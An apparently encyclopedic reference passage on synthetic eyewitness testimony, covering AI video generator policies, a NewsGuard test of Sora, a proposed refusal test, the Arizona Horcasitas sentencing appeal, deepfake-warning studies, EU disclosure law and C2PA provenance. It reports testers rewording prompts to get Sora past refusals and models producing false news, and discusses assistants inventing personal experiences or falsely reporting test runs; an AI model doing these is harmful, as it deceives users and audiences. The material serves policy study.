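OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the Sora website and app closed on 26 April 2026. It set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the generator. OpenAI's rules still cover ChatGPT and its other products, and the other companies compared here still offer their generators.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to it. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older. Synthesia and HeyGen sell avatars, which are synthetic presenters that read out a customer's script. Synthesia splits its rules between its *Acceptable Use Policy* and help pages such as *Platform Integrity*, while HeyGen (2024) has a single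 moderation policy.

| Company | Real person's likeness | Invented speaker | Officials and politics | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | No "deceit" or "impersonation" | No "election interference" or political campaigning | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |
| Anthropic | No impersonation that misleads people about a statement's origin | No "fake personas" that do the same | No "fabricated statements" in the name of real officials or candidates | "Clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" |
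| Google | No impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | No "deceptive actions" | No deceptive claims about "governmental or democratic processes" | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work; substantial public benefit |
| Synthesia | No impersonation, with room for satire and history | Stock avatars may not voice "experiences" as their own | No stock avatars in political campaigns without Synthesia's written consent | Clearly labelled training and role-play |
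| HeyGen | "Explicit consent" of the person shown | No misinformation | No political content | None for satire or fiction |

Rules about using a real person's likeness are easier to apply because that person can give or withhold consent. HeyGen also requires its own written approval for the voices of celebrities, public figures and candidates. For a dead person's voice, it requires documents from whoever has the legal right to authorise the use. That requirement would hinder most of the "digital resurrections" of Russian soldiers.

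Nobody can consent on behalf of an invented conscript. Google's impersonation clause doesn't cover him, because it protects "an individual (living or dead)". General rules against deceit, misinformation and fake personas do apply, but whether a clip deceives depends on what the user later does with it, and whether it misinforms depends on facts about the front line that a generator may not have. A company can check a consent form when a customer uploads a real person's face, but it has no comparable document to ask for when the face is invented.

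Synthesia comes closest to banning invented witnesses outright. Its stock avatars, which use the faces of hired actors, may not state opinions or describe experiences as their own. The rule probably protects the actors as much as the audience, since the company also forbids customers to suggest that an actor really holds a view or has an illness. Diaz-Gomes explains in *Disagreeable Content*, another Synthesia help page, that news reports require an enterprise plan and an avatar made from a particular person. Stock avatars may not give patient testimonials, even on enterprise plans. The help pages forbid impersonation with any avatar, but the impersonation clause in the Acceptable Use Policy covers only content from non-enterprise plans.

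Anthropic has the most detailed rules on influence operations. They prohibit fake media outlets and hidden sponsorship. They also address fakes that confirm each other, by prohibiting networks of sites "posing as unaffiliated sources corroborating the same claims" to mislead search engines and AI systems. Anthropic's guidance on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, also forbids customers from using them to automate influence operations.

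Companies enforce these rules at different points. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes moderation at the point of creation, and Synthesia told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it screened all content before clients received it. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for signs of misuse, according to a support page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. HeyGen warns that its automated checks do not establish that every voice or use is authorised.

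Broad bans are simpler to enforce, but they also block legitimate uses. DomoAI, a video generator, prohibits AI content meant for legal, law-enforcement, immigration or asylum purposes. This rules out a fabricated asylum statement, but also a training film for the officials who interview asylum seekers. Anthropic used to restrict political uses broadly. Its *Usage Policy Update* explains that users found this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters.

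### How often generators comply

Rubinson and Chomnalez tested Sora two weeks after its release. They took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. They typed each claim in as a plain statement, and if Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that had come from Russian influence operations.

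The 80% figure depends partly on the testers' decision to leave out six claims about officials. If they had kept those claims and Sora had refused every one, it would have complied with 16 of 26, or 62%. The figure is also based on only 20 claims. If those were a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%.

Few of the videos were testimony in the strict sense. Most showed a news anchor reading the false claim. One was a fake recording of an election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots. The closest to a false witness was a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson, who blamed the choice of half-time performer for the company's decision not to sponsor the Super Bowl. The test shows that Sora readily made false news, but only suggests how it would have responded to requests for fake eyewitnesses.

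The refusals were also inconsistent. Sora initially refused nine claims, then made videos for five of them when they were reworded. It would not show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-wing protesters, yet its videos of police apparently doing much the same were already circulating. The other refusals concerned Tylenol and autism, Covid vaccines and cancer, and an alleged Israeli plot behind an attack on a British synagogue. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not determine how the refused claims differed from those Sora accepted. Protections for public figures were more reliable but not perfect. One request produced a man who resembled Zelenskyy, but the same request failed on several accounts five days later.

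The main problem was that the generator didn't apply OpenAI's existing rules. When NewsGuard asked about the videos, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a ban on misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether language models follow their developers' published specifications, notes "significant gaps" between the specifications and the models' behavior. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) concedes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

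Other evidence about compliance doesn't give a usable rate. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) relays a *Guardian* report in which researchers got Sora to make videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, despite terms that prohibited content promoting violence. The Sora and Veo logos on some of the crying-soldier clips show that OpenAI's and Google's generators made false witnesses, but not how many requests the generators refused. The Sora figures also describe a product that no longer exists.

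A better test would ask current generators for first-person witnesses and count every attempt. It would also include legitimate requests, such as those for drama and training films, because a generator that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### When the user goes elsewhere

The most serious objection to relying on refusal is that a user refused by one company can try another, or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When the model runs on a private computer, no company monitors the requests, and the user can remove any tendency to refuse that the model learned in training.

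The closure of the Sora app in April 2026 gives a rough idea of what happens when one source disappears. New videos of invented Ukrainian soldiers kept appearing, and ISW's count of suspected flag videos rose over the summer, so the closure did not end the practice. Some of these videos could still have come from Sora's API, which was due to stay open until late September, and no one can say how many fakes there would have been if the app had stayed open.

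The effect of refusal depends on how many refused users give up. Suppose that 80% of would-be fakes go first to generators run by companies, that these generators refuse 90% of them, and that half of the refused users then succeed elsewhere. Refusal would prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, of the fakes. If nine in ten succeeded elsewhere, it would prevent about 7%. These rates are invented, and the share who succeed elsewhere is surely lower for pages seeking advertising money than for intelligence services.

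A company has good reason to refuse to fabricate witnesses even if its refusal won't prevent all false ones, and a user who moves to a less careful generator may end up with a worse fake. But audiences, platforms and courts will still encounter synthetic witnesses however well the large companies behave.

### A four-part test

The following test is this reference's own synthesis. No company named here has published it as its rule. A generator should refuse a request if the result would meet all four conditions:

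1. **A claim about a real event.** The item tells its audience that something happened, or is happening, in the actual world. An event that never took place counts if the item presents it as fact.
2. **A speaker who seems to know.** The speaker appears to have seen or lived through the event, or to hold an office that would give knowledge of it.
3. **Words that no such person said.** The statement does not come from the witness or official whom the audience would take to be speaking.
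4. **A form likely to pass as a record.** A stranger who came across the item without its caption could take it for a genuine recording, post or statement.

Each condition keeps the test from forbidding something legitimate. Without the first, the test would forbid wholly invented stories. Without the second, it would apply to every presenter, and without the third, it would rule out re-enactments of what people really said. The fourth allows theatre, cartoons and obvious jokes about real events.

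The usual objection to such tests is that the generator can't see the requester's intent. OpenAI's Model Spec acknowledges this problem for the API, where the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user besides the developer, or what that user sees. A stated purpose doesn't settle the matter, because it is easy to type and may be false, as the Zurich researchers' claim of consent was.

For this reason, the test depends mainly on the item and little on the user's explanation. Makers of film money similarly don't need to investigate each customer if the notes are visibly props. A generator can offer a director a conscript from an invented army, or a scene with cuts and camera angles that no soldier's phone could produce, and decline to make a version that looks ready to post on TikTok.

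The table applies the test to eight requests.

| Request | Real event? | Speaker seems to know? | Words nobody said? | Passes as a record? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film scene of a conscript breaking down, shot as drama | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Make |
| Satire in which a president sings a confession of election fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Make, subject to likeness rules |
| Police training interview about a robbery in an invented town | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Make |
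| Avatar reading a real trial transcript word for word | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Make, with a notice |
| Real survivor giving her own account through an invented face | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Make, with a notice |
| Conscript filming himself on the way to Pokrovsk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Election official admitting on camera to destroying ballots in a real election | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
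| Chatbot writing as an assault survivor to win a forum argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The answer on the film scene is the hardest to accept, because some films imitate phone footage and their directors would be refused for honest work. They could still hire an actor or arrange the project with the company in advance. OpenAI already allows case-by-case exceptions for specific partners, though its policy gives national security as the example and does not mention film. The rule can also fail to stop deception, because someone may cut ten seconds from an acceptable drama and post them as real. The generator cannot prevent that, any more than a film studio can.

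Whether a generator should refuse satire depends on how obvious the joke is. A video of a president singing meets only three of the four conditions, but one of a president confessing quietly at a desk meets all four, even if the user calls it satire. A company's other rules may still prohibit the singing video. Synthesia allows respectful satire of famous people with custom avatars but not stock ones, and HeyGen prohibits political content, with no exception for jokes.

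Training is an easier case because a practice interview doesn't need a real street or suspect. Synthesia expressly permits clearly labelled exercises that a reasonable viewer would not take to describe a real person. If the police wanted a synthetic victim of a real unsolved robbery to name a real suspect, the first condition would hold and the answer would change.

The generator has to confirm that the words in the trial transcript are real. A user could paste in an invented transcript, so a court document is better evidence than the user's word. Changing or adding a line would make the third condition apply again, and leaving lines out can also mislead. Having an invented person read the transcript is also safer than copying the witness's face, which would require the witness's consent.

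The best reason not to ban synthetic witnesses altogether is that a survivor who would be in danger if recognised may need an invented face to give her own testimony. Here too, the generator would need some evidence that she exists. Avatar companies already obtain consent from the people whose faces they copy, and a similar step could confirm privately that a real person made a statement, though not that the statement is true.

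Text is the hardest medium to judge because a first-person paragraph about an assault looks the same in a short story as in a forum post. The assistant has to go by where the text will be used, and it can ask if the request doesn't make that clear. An agent that will post the text itself already has this information. When a real survivor wants help with her own account, the assistant should help without adding details she hasn't given. Added details would make the account less accurate and, as the experiment with the agreeing chatbot suggests, could also change what she remembers.

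The test covers only testimony. An anonymous news anchor who reads out a false report is not a witness, so the test would allow most of NewsGuard's Sora videos. It would also allow a video of a silent soldier raising a flag in a village that his army has not taken. Other rules against misinformation have to cover those videos.

### Can an assistant claim experiences of its own?

An assistant can also give invented testimony without being asked to. When a user asks about pushchairs, for example, it might say it used one with its own twins, who don't exist. Language models easily produce such claims because they learned from text in which people often appeal to their own lives.

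Company rules partly address fabricated witnesses. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI forbids customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, which rules out an AI "doctor" that cites years of clinical experience. Synthesia's ban on stock avatars with experiences of their own is more directly relevant, though it concerns video presenters. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two relevant changes to the Model Spec from August 2026: a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clearer guidance on false premises. A user who asks what the assistant learned from raising its children is relying on a false premise.

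An assistant should therefore never present an invented human biography as fact. If it has a source, it can instead say that many parents complain about a certain pushchair, and the reader loses nothing useful.

Claims about its own work, however, can be true. An agent that has opened a file or run a program may have information that the user lacks, so it can legitimately report, "I ran the tests and two failed." The software's logs can confirm this. If the logs show no test run, the report is false, and this matters more than the imaginary twins because the user may act on the report at once.

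Claims about feelings are harder to check because no log can establish whether a conversation upset an assistant. A fluent description of distress is weak evidence, since the model has read so many human ones. Nobody can justify a flat claim that the assistant suffered or a flat denial that there could be anything to report. The assistant can say that the question is open and that its own words are poor evidence either way.

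The view still allows role-play. A journalist might ask an assistant to play a frightened veteran so that she can practise an interview, knowing that his memories are fiction. The assistant should stop playing him if she sincerely asks whether the events happened, or begins to treat his answers as evidence about the war.

A developer may build a fabricated witness into a product, such as a support service whose chatbot speaks as a recovered addict. Even users who have seen a notice that they are talking to an AI may draw hope from a recovery that never happened. The developer could instead have the chatbot quote real accounts from people who agreed to share them.

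## The view that synthetic testimony is acceptable when disclosed

Supporters of disclosure believe a synthetic speaker does harm only by deceiving people. They argue that telling the audience about the AI removes that harm, so a ban would only deprive people of uses they value. But a maker can disclose two different facts, that AI made the face or voice and that the person shown never said the words. Laws and platform rules mostly require the first. In September 2026 an Arizona court ruled that disclosing the use of AI did not make it fair for a judge to rely on a video in which an AI version of a dead man forgave his killer.

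### What a ban would cost

At American sentencing hearings, relatives of a homicide victim can tell the judge about their loss. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court approved such statements even in death penalty cases. The relatives already speak as the victim's representatives and often say what the victim would have wanted. In an essay that appears in Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing Through AI?*, the law professor Paul Cassell calls an AI-made statement a useful innovation that courts should generally allow, within reasonable limits.

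The case is stronger for witnesses in danger. David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution in the Russian republic of Chechnya. Software replaced their faces with those of volunteers, which hid their identities but, unlike a blurred silhouette, kept their expressions visible. The film discloses the disguises at the start, and a slight softness around the altered faces reminds viewers of them. One man, Maxim Lapunov, decided to go public, and his digital face dissolves to show his own.

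These refugees exist and the words are theirs, so they are not synthetic witnesses in the sense used so far. But the disguise removes one of the checks that exposed the weeping conscript, because a facial recognition search would lead to a volunteer. Viewers have to trust France, who met the refugees and put his name to the film. When an anonymous account posts a crying soldier with the note "face changed for his safety", viewers have no named person to trust, and the note could easily hide the fact that the soldier doesn't exist.

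WITNESS, a group that trains people to film human rights abuses, accepts the use of AI to disguise people under certain conditions. It asks advocates in its guidance to tell audiences what they altered, get informed consent from the people concerned, and avoid uses that make authentic footage easier to dismiss. Amnesty International was criticised on the last point in 2023, when it illustrated posts about police violence in Colombia with labelled AI-generated pictures of protesters. It wanted to protect real protesters from reprisals. Critics replied that real photographs existed and that fake ones would help the police deny the abuses. Amnesty withdrew the pictures.

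There are milder cases in history and art. In *In Event of Moon Disaster* (2019), a project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a synthetic Richard Nixon delivers the speech that his speechwriter had drafted in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died. Nixon never gave the speech. *Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, used a synthetic voice to read a few lines that Bourdain had written. The film didn't tell the audience which lines those were, and many viewers felt cheated.

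Arizona's supreme court uses two synthetic presenters, named Daniel and Victoria, to explain its rulings in short videos. The account they give is clearly the court's. According to Fortune (2025), the justice who writes an opinion also drafts a news release about it, and the whole bench must approve the wording. An AI-generated video takes about 30 minutes to make, while an ordinary one can take hours.

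### State v. Horcasitas

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A jury found him guilty, but the verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

The sentencing was in Phoenix on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that more than 20 people were in the courtroom. Ten of them spoke for Pelkey, and nearly 50 others had written to the judge, Todd Lang. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played an AI video of her brother addressing the court. She had struggled to work out what he would say, and thought of having an AI likeness say it. NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court* reports that her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, learned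 of the video only the night before. Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, but she changed her mind after watching it.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), drawing on the appeal judges' opinion, reports that the video began with the avatar disclosing that he was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The avatar also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. Some real footage of Pelkey followed. Wales wrote all of the avatar's words, including his statement to Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," and his suggestion that Horcasitas and Pelkey could have been friends in another life.

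Lang said, "I loved that AI." He felt that it "was genuine" and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day. He also said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," though the family had asked for it, as CBS News reported at the time.

Prosecutors wanted nine years and the defence seven. Lang imposed ten and a half, which was the normal term for the offence and, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors, also the longest available. He imposed it just after the speech about forgiveness, and acknowledged that it was more than the state had asked for. The speech may have made Pelkey seem a greater loss, or Lang may have settled on the term for other reasons.

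Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike figure gave invented statements "undue emotional weight" and an air of authority. The state replied that the video reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, that the two had been close, and that the video was consistent with a statement Pelkey had once written, which his brother read in court. The victims' relatives had their own lawyer, and the docket in Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists a separate brief from them, filed in May 2026. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and differed little from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

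On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence and ordered a new sentencing. He had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, which is harder to show than an ordinary mistake, and the judges found that he had done so.

### Why the disclaimer did not help

The court started from an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*, in which the sentencer saw photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs were nearly too prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment. Pelkey's video, in the judges' words, showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* (2026) quotes the same passage.

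When a sister testifies that her brother would have forgiven his killer, she is giving her opinion, and the judge can allow for grief, affection or wishful thinking. If her brother appears to say it himself, the judge can no longer weigh it as her opinion. The court wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. It pointed to the avatar's claim to be a true representation and added, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, describes this as a problem of attribution, which disclosing the video's artificial origin did not fix. The real footage in the video was acceptable.

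The scope of the ruling is less clear. On a narrow reading, the opening notice failed because it covered only the technology, and the avatar then vouched for itself, which undid any caution the notice had produced. A notice such as "My sister wrote this, and I never said it" might then have been enough. On a broad reading, no notice can work, because a familiar face and voice will always make the words seem to be the dead man's. The broad reading fits the court's language better. The state had argued that everyone knew the video was Wales's work, and the judges were not persuaded.

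Lang's remarks give the court some support. He knew that AI had made the video, yet he spoke of "his obvious forgiveness" and of what he had not heard "him" ask for, as a person would when talking about a witness. But people also talk this way about characters in a play, and people who knew Pelkey had given other evidence of his forgiving nature. The appeal judges conceded that they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, though they had "no question it played a role".

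Wales told 404 Media that the family respected the ruling. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), she says she had wanted to sway the judge, and she thinks families should have every opportunity to convey a life of 37 years in a two-hour hearing. No jury saw the video, which she made only after the guilty verdict. She considers it unfair to judge Lang by a soundbite, since he spoke for about half an hour and, by her account, mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. Wales compared the case to the early resistance to photographs in court, which took about 15 years and several landmark cases to overcome.

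Her comparison with photography is weaker than she suggests. Courts came to accept photographs as records of something in front of a lens, and the central statement in her video was not such a record. Her plan for the new hearing, which had no date as of early October, is a better answer. She is ready to read the script she wrote for her brother aloud herself, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." If she reads it, Lang will hear the same words from their author, and Horcasitas will have much weaker grounds to object.

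The ethicist Derek Leben, quoted in ISPR's *Family creates AI video to depict Arizona man addressing his killer in court*, asked whether later avatars would be faithful to what victims wanted, though he did not question Wales's intentions. Nobody can check whether an avatar is faithful in this way. A family that wanted revenge could write an equally lifelike speech demanding it, and the opening disclosure would be just as accurate.

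### Do warnings remove a video's influence?

Lang was only one judge on one day, but experiments on far more people, some described earlier, also suggest that disclosure only partly works.

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The third was discussed earlier. In the first two, Americans watched a 60-second film, apparently shot in secret in a bar, in which a fictional official named John Carter admitted taking a bribe. An actor played Carter, and the researchers made the deepfake by replacing his face with another actor's. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out his confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt on the −3 to 3 scale described earlier.

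The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who had read a warning that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The averages differed by nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.96), which psychologists would call large. The finding hardest to reconcile with the disclosure view is that the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them cited what Carter said in it to explain his guilt.

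The second experiment, with 275 people, added a real video, an unwarned group and a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video has been flagged" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. The true figure could be quite different, because each of these groups had only 34 to 40 people. The remaining effect was still moderate (d = 0.60).

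The right-hand column matters for real witnesses because warnings can also weaken belief in genuine testimony. The general reminder made viewers of the real video less sure of Carter's guilt, though no more likely to call the video a fake. Wrongly flagging the video as a deepfake did more damage. Without a warning, 35 of 39 viewers judged Carter guilty because of the real confession, compared with 25 of 38 when the researchers flagged it. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings, and against labelling a video until it is certain to be fake.

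A fair objection to these experiments is that Carter is fictional, so participants were judging a made-up man from a video that was fake within a made-up story. Some may have taken the confession as the author's way of telling them the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out. They also point out that film audiences judge characters guilty of crimes they saw on screen. This shows that people can make such judgments about fictional characters, but it also somewhat supports the objection.

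The larger study of a synthetic eyewitness by Spearing and colleagues has the same weakness but far more participants. In its first experiment, the warning accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was a deepfake, but only about 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the accused politician was. People evidently accepted the label more readily than they gave up the accusation. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike incomplete stories, and without the witness's testimony the hit-and-run has no known driver, so they keep blaming the only suspect. If that is right, a warning should work better when it comes with another explanation of the event. The experiments did not test this.

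These results probably overstate how well labels work, because the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while a label on social media is small and easy to miss. But some of the harm may be brief. PsyPost describes research in which fact-checks of political deepfakes reduced belief in the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of a week, though a judge who sees synthetic testimony at a sentencing hearing will rule sooner than that.

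None of the experiments tested the distinction that mattered in Arizona. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning came with a definition of deepfakes as videos of people doing or saying what they "did not, in reality, do or say". Spearing and colleagues told viewers that the content was "likely to be false". Both warnings therefore combined three messages: AI made this, the person never said it, and it is probably untrue. A bare "AI-generated" label conveys only the first and might have less effect.

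### The European duty to disclose

The European Union's AI Act makes the disclosure view law. Article 50 sets separate duties for the companies that make AI systems ("providers") and for those who use them ("deployers").

Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, unless the system only helps with standard editing or leaves the input substantially unchanged. They must also ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless that is obvious. Deployers must clearly disclose that a deepfake is artificial by the time people first see or hear it. A company that breaches these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

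There are several exceptions:

- **Art and satire.** If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Closing credits might do for a film.
- **Crime.** The duty does not cover uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.
- **Edited text.** AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest needs a disclosure, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
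- **Private use.** A person who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer at all.

The last exception applies to some of the people who post fake soldiers from home, although one who earns advertising money from the posts would struggle to call the activity personal. The Act's definition of a deepfake is another weakness. It covers content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A fake Zelenskyy plainly qualifies, but an invented conscript resembles no existing person, so a regulator would have to rely on the resemblance to the real army and the real siege around him. That reading seems reasonable, but courts have yet to test it.

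Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on 2 December 2026. The extension covers only those marks, so the deployer's duty to tell viewers about a deepfake still applies from August.

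One critic of the marks, Mike Masnick, argued in an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page that the Act addresses a threat that never really materialised, at the expense of people who use the tools properly. He was writing mainly about text, after Anthropic had explained how it would watermark Claude's output, which he thought went beyond what the law requires. The spread of fake soldiers makes it hard to accept that the threat never materialised for video, but his concern for people who use the tools properly has some force. A refugee who testifies with a synthetic face is one of them, and an "AI-generated" label could lead viewers to treat her testimony as they treated John Carter's wrongly flagged confession.

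Nothing in Article 50 requires the deployer to state whose words the audience is hearing. Wales's opening notice would probably have satisfied it.

### Platform labels on war footage

The large platforms have their own rules. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content and displays a more prominent label on videos about sensitive subjects such as news and elections. Meta requires disclosure for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. TikTok also requires a label, but it bans some AI content even when it is labeled, including fake depictions of crisis events and of authoritative sources.

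X added a rule for war videos in March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war. A user who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was made with AI loses access to the platform's revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days, and permanently after a further offence. The penalty may deter people who post videos of crying soldiers for money, but not a state or any account that was never in the scheme.

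The rule also lets a poster keep the money by adding a label. A labelled video of a conscript begging for his life is still a false claim about the war, and some viewers will believe it, as the comments under the labelled American videos showed. TikTok's approach is more sensible for this material, since a ban, like a generator's refusal, has little effect on honest users.

### Where disclosure is enough

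The cases are fairly easy to sort once the two facts are separated. A New York case provides the missing combination. In 2025, a man representing himself before an appeals court played a video of an AI avatar presenting his argument, without telling the judges what it was. They rejected the video and objected to being misled (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The argument was his own, so a simple notice would have resolved their complaint.

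| Case | Did the audience know about the AI? | Whose words? | Would an "AI-made" notice be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's court presenters | Yes | The court's | Yes |
| New York litigant | No | His own | Yes |
| Bourdain's synthetic voice | Not which lines | His own | Yes, if it marked the lines |
| Nixon's moon speech | Yes | His speechwriter's | No; viewers must also learn that he never gave it |
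| Disguised refugees | Yes | Their own | No; someone must vouch for them |
| Pelkey's avatar | Yes | His sister's | No |
| Labelled crying soldier | Sometimes | An unknown scriptwriter's | No |

Disclosing the technology is enough when the words have a real and obvious author who stands behind them. It is not enough for Pelkey's avatar, because the audience also needs to know that he never forgave anyone on camera. For the refugees, it wrongly suggests that their words are synthetic too. They need a notice closer to "Her face is synthetic, her words are her own", from a person or organisation willing to be held accountable for it.

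Authorship notices also have limits. They work in a museum or a memorial, where little depends on whether a visitor starts to think of the words as Nixon's. In a sentencing, years of a man's life can depend on whether the judge makes the same mistake, and a family loses little by reading the statement aloud instead. The generator test proposed earlier would probably let Wales make her video, since viewers were told it was AI, but that doesn't mean a judge should rely on it.

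A fairly inexpensive experiment could test the Arizona court's view that no disclaimer could work. Researchers could give people the file of a fictional manslaughter case and ask them for a sentence in years. One group would see the victim's sister read a statement of what he would have said. Three other groups would see his avatar deliver the same statement in the first person. The first of these would see no notice, the second would see "AI-generated", and the third would see "His sister wrote these words. He never said them." A fifth group would see no statement. Researchers would also ask all participants whether the victim had forgiven the defendant.

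The most important comparison is between the sister and the avatar with the full notice, because those two groups know the same facts. If their sentences and their answers about forgiveness match, the court was wrong about disclaimers, and lawmakers should require notices about authorship. If the avatar still moves people more, its face and voice have an effect that a notice can't undo, and the case for keeping such videos out of sentencing is strong. Reliably detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 people per group, or 2,000 in all, fewer than Spearing and colleagues recruited. The researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as a match. They should also recruit some judges, who may be better than the public at setting a video aside, or may wrongly believe they are.

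## The view that trust should rest on signed records of origin

Supporters of signed provenance records want to help honest people prove that their recordings are genuine, rather than rely on labels. Labels identify synthetic testimony only when its makers admit that they used AI, and people who fake soldiers' testimony rarely do. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of mainly technology and news companies. A valid record is good evidence of where a file came from but much weaker evidence that the testimony in it is true, because an actor can lie in front of a camera that signs everything it records.

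### The case for proving what is genuine

Better generators will make fewer of the visible mistakes that exposed many of the fake Ukrainian soldiers. Digital signatures don't weaken as generators improve, because forging one requires the signer's secret key. Checking a signature also gives a yes or no answer, while a detector gives a probability.

Eddan Katz of Encypher, a start-up that works on such records, made a similar argument when California's AI transparency law took effect. He said companies can verify a record instead of trying to detect AI in the content (Piedmont Exedra, *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, 2026). In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (2026), the Japanese journalist 小寺 uses the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster to describe how people first hoped C2PA would expose fakes but now see it more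 as a way to prove that footage is real.

Human rights groups had that second purpose from the start. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building their own capture tools about 15 years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. A signed record reduces this advantage, because an officer who dismisses a soldier's video as AI-generated would have to explain how a real camera came to sign it.

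Institutions that publish through their own channels may benefit most from signed records. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial of C2PA records on some of its content, as Government Communications' *Content Credentials* explains. If a parliament signed every official video of its members, an unsigned clip of a lawmaker calling for surrender would look suspicious, though it could still be real, because other people film lawmakers too.

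### One interview, from camera to platform

Suppose a reporter uses a signing video camera to interview a nurse who says she saw a missile hit her hospital. Under the C2PA specification, the camera writes statements, called assertions, about the file. They can include the camera's model, the time and the location. One assertion must list the actions that produced the file, and here the only action is "created".

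The camera also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash, so the hash ties the record to this exact recording. The camera then lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, known less technically as a Content Credential.

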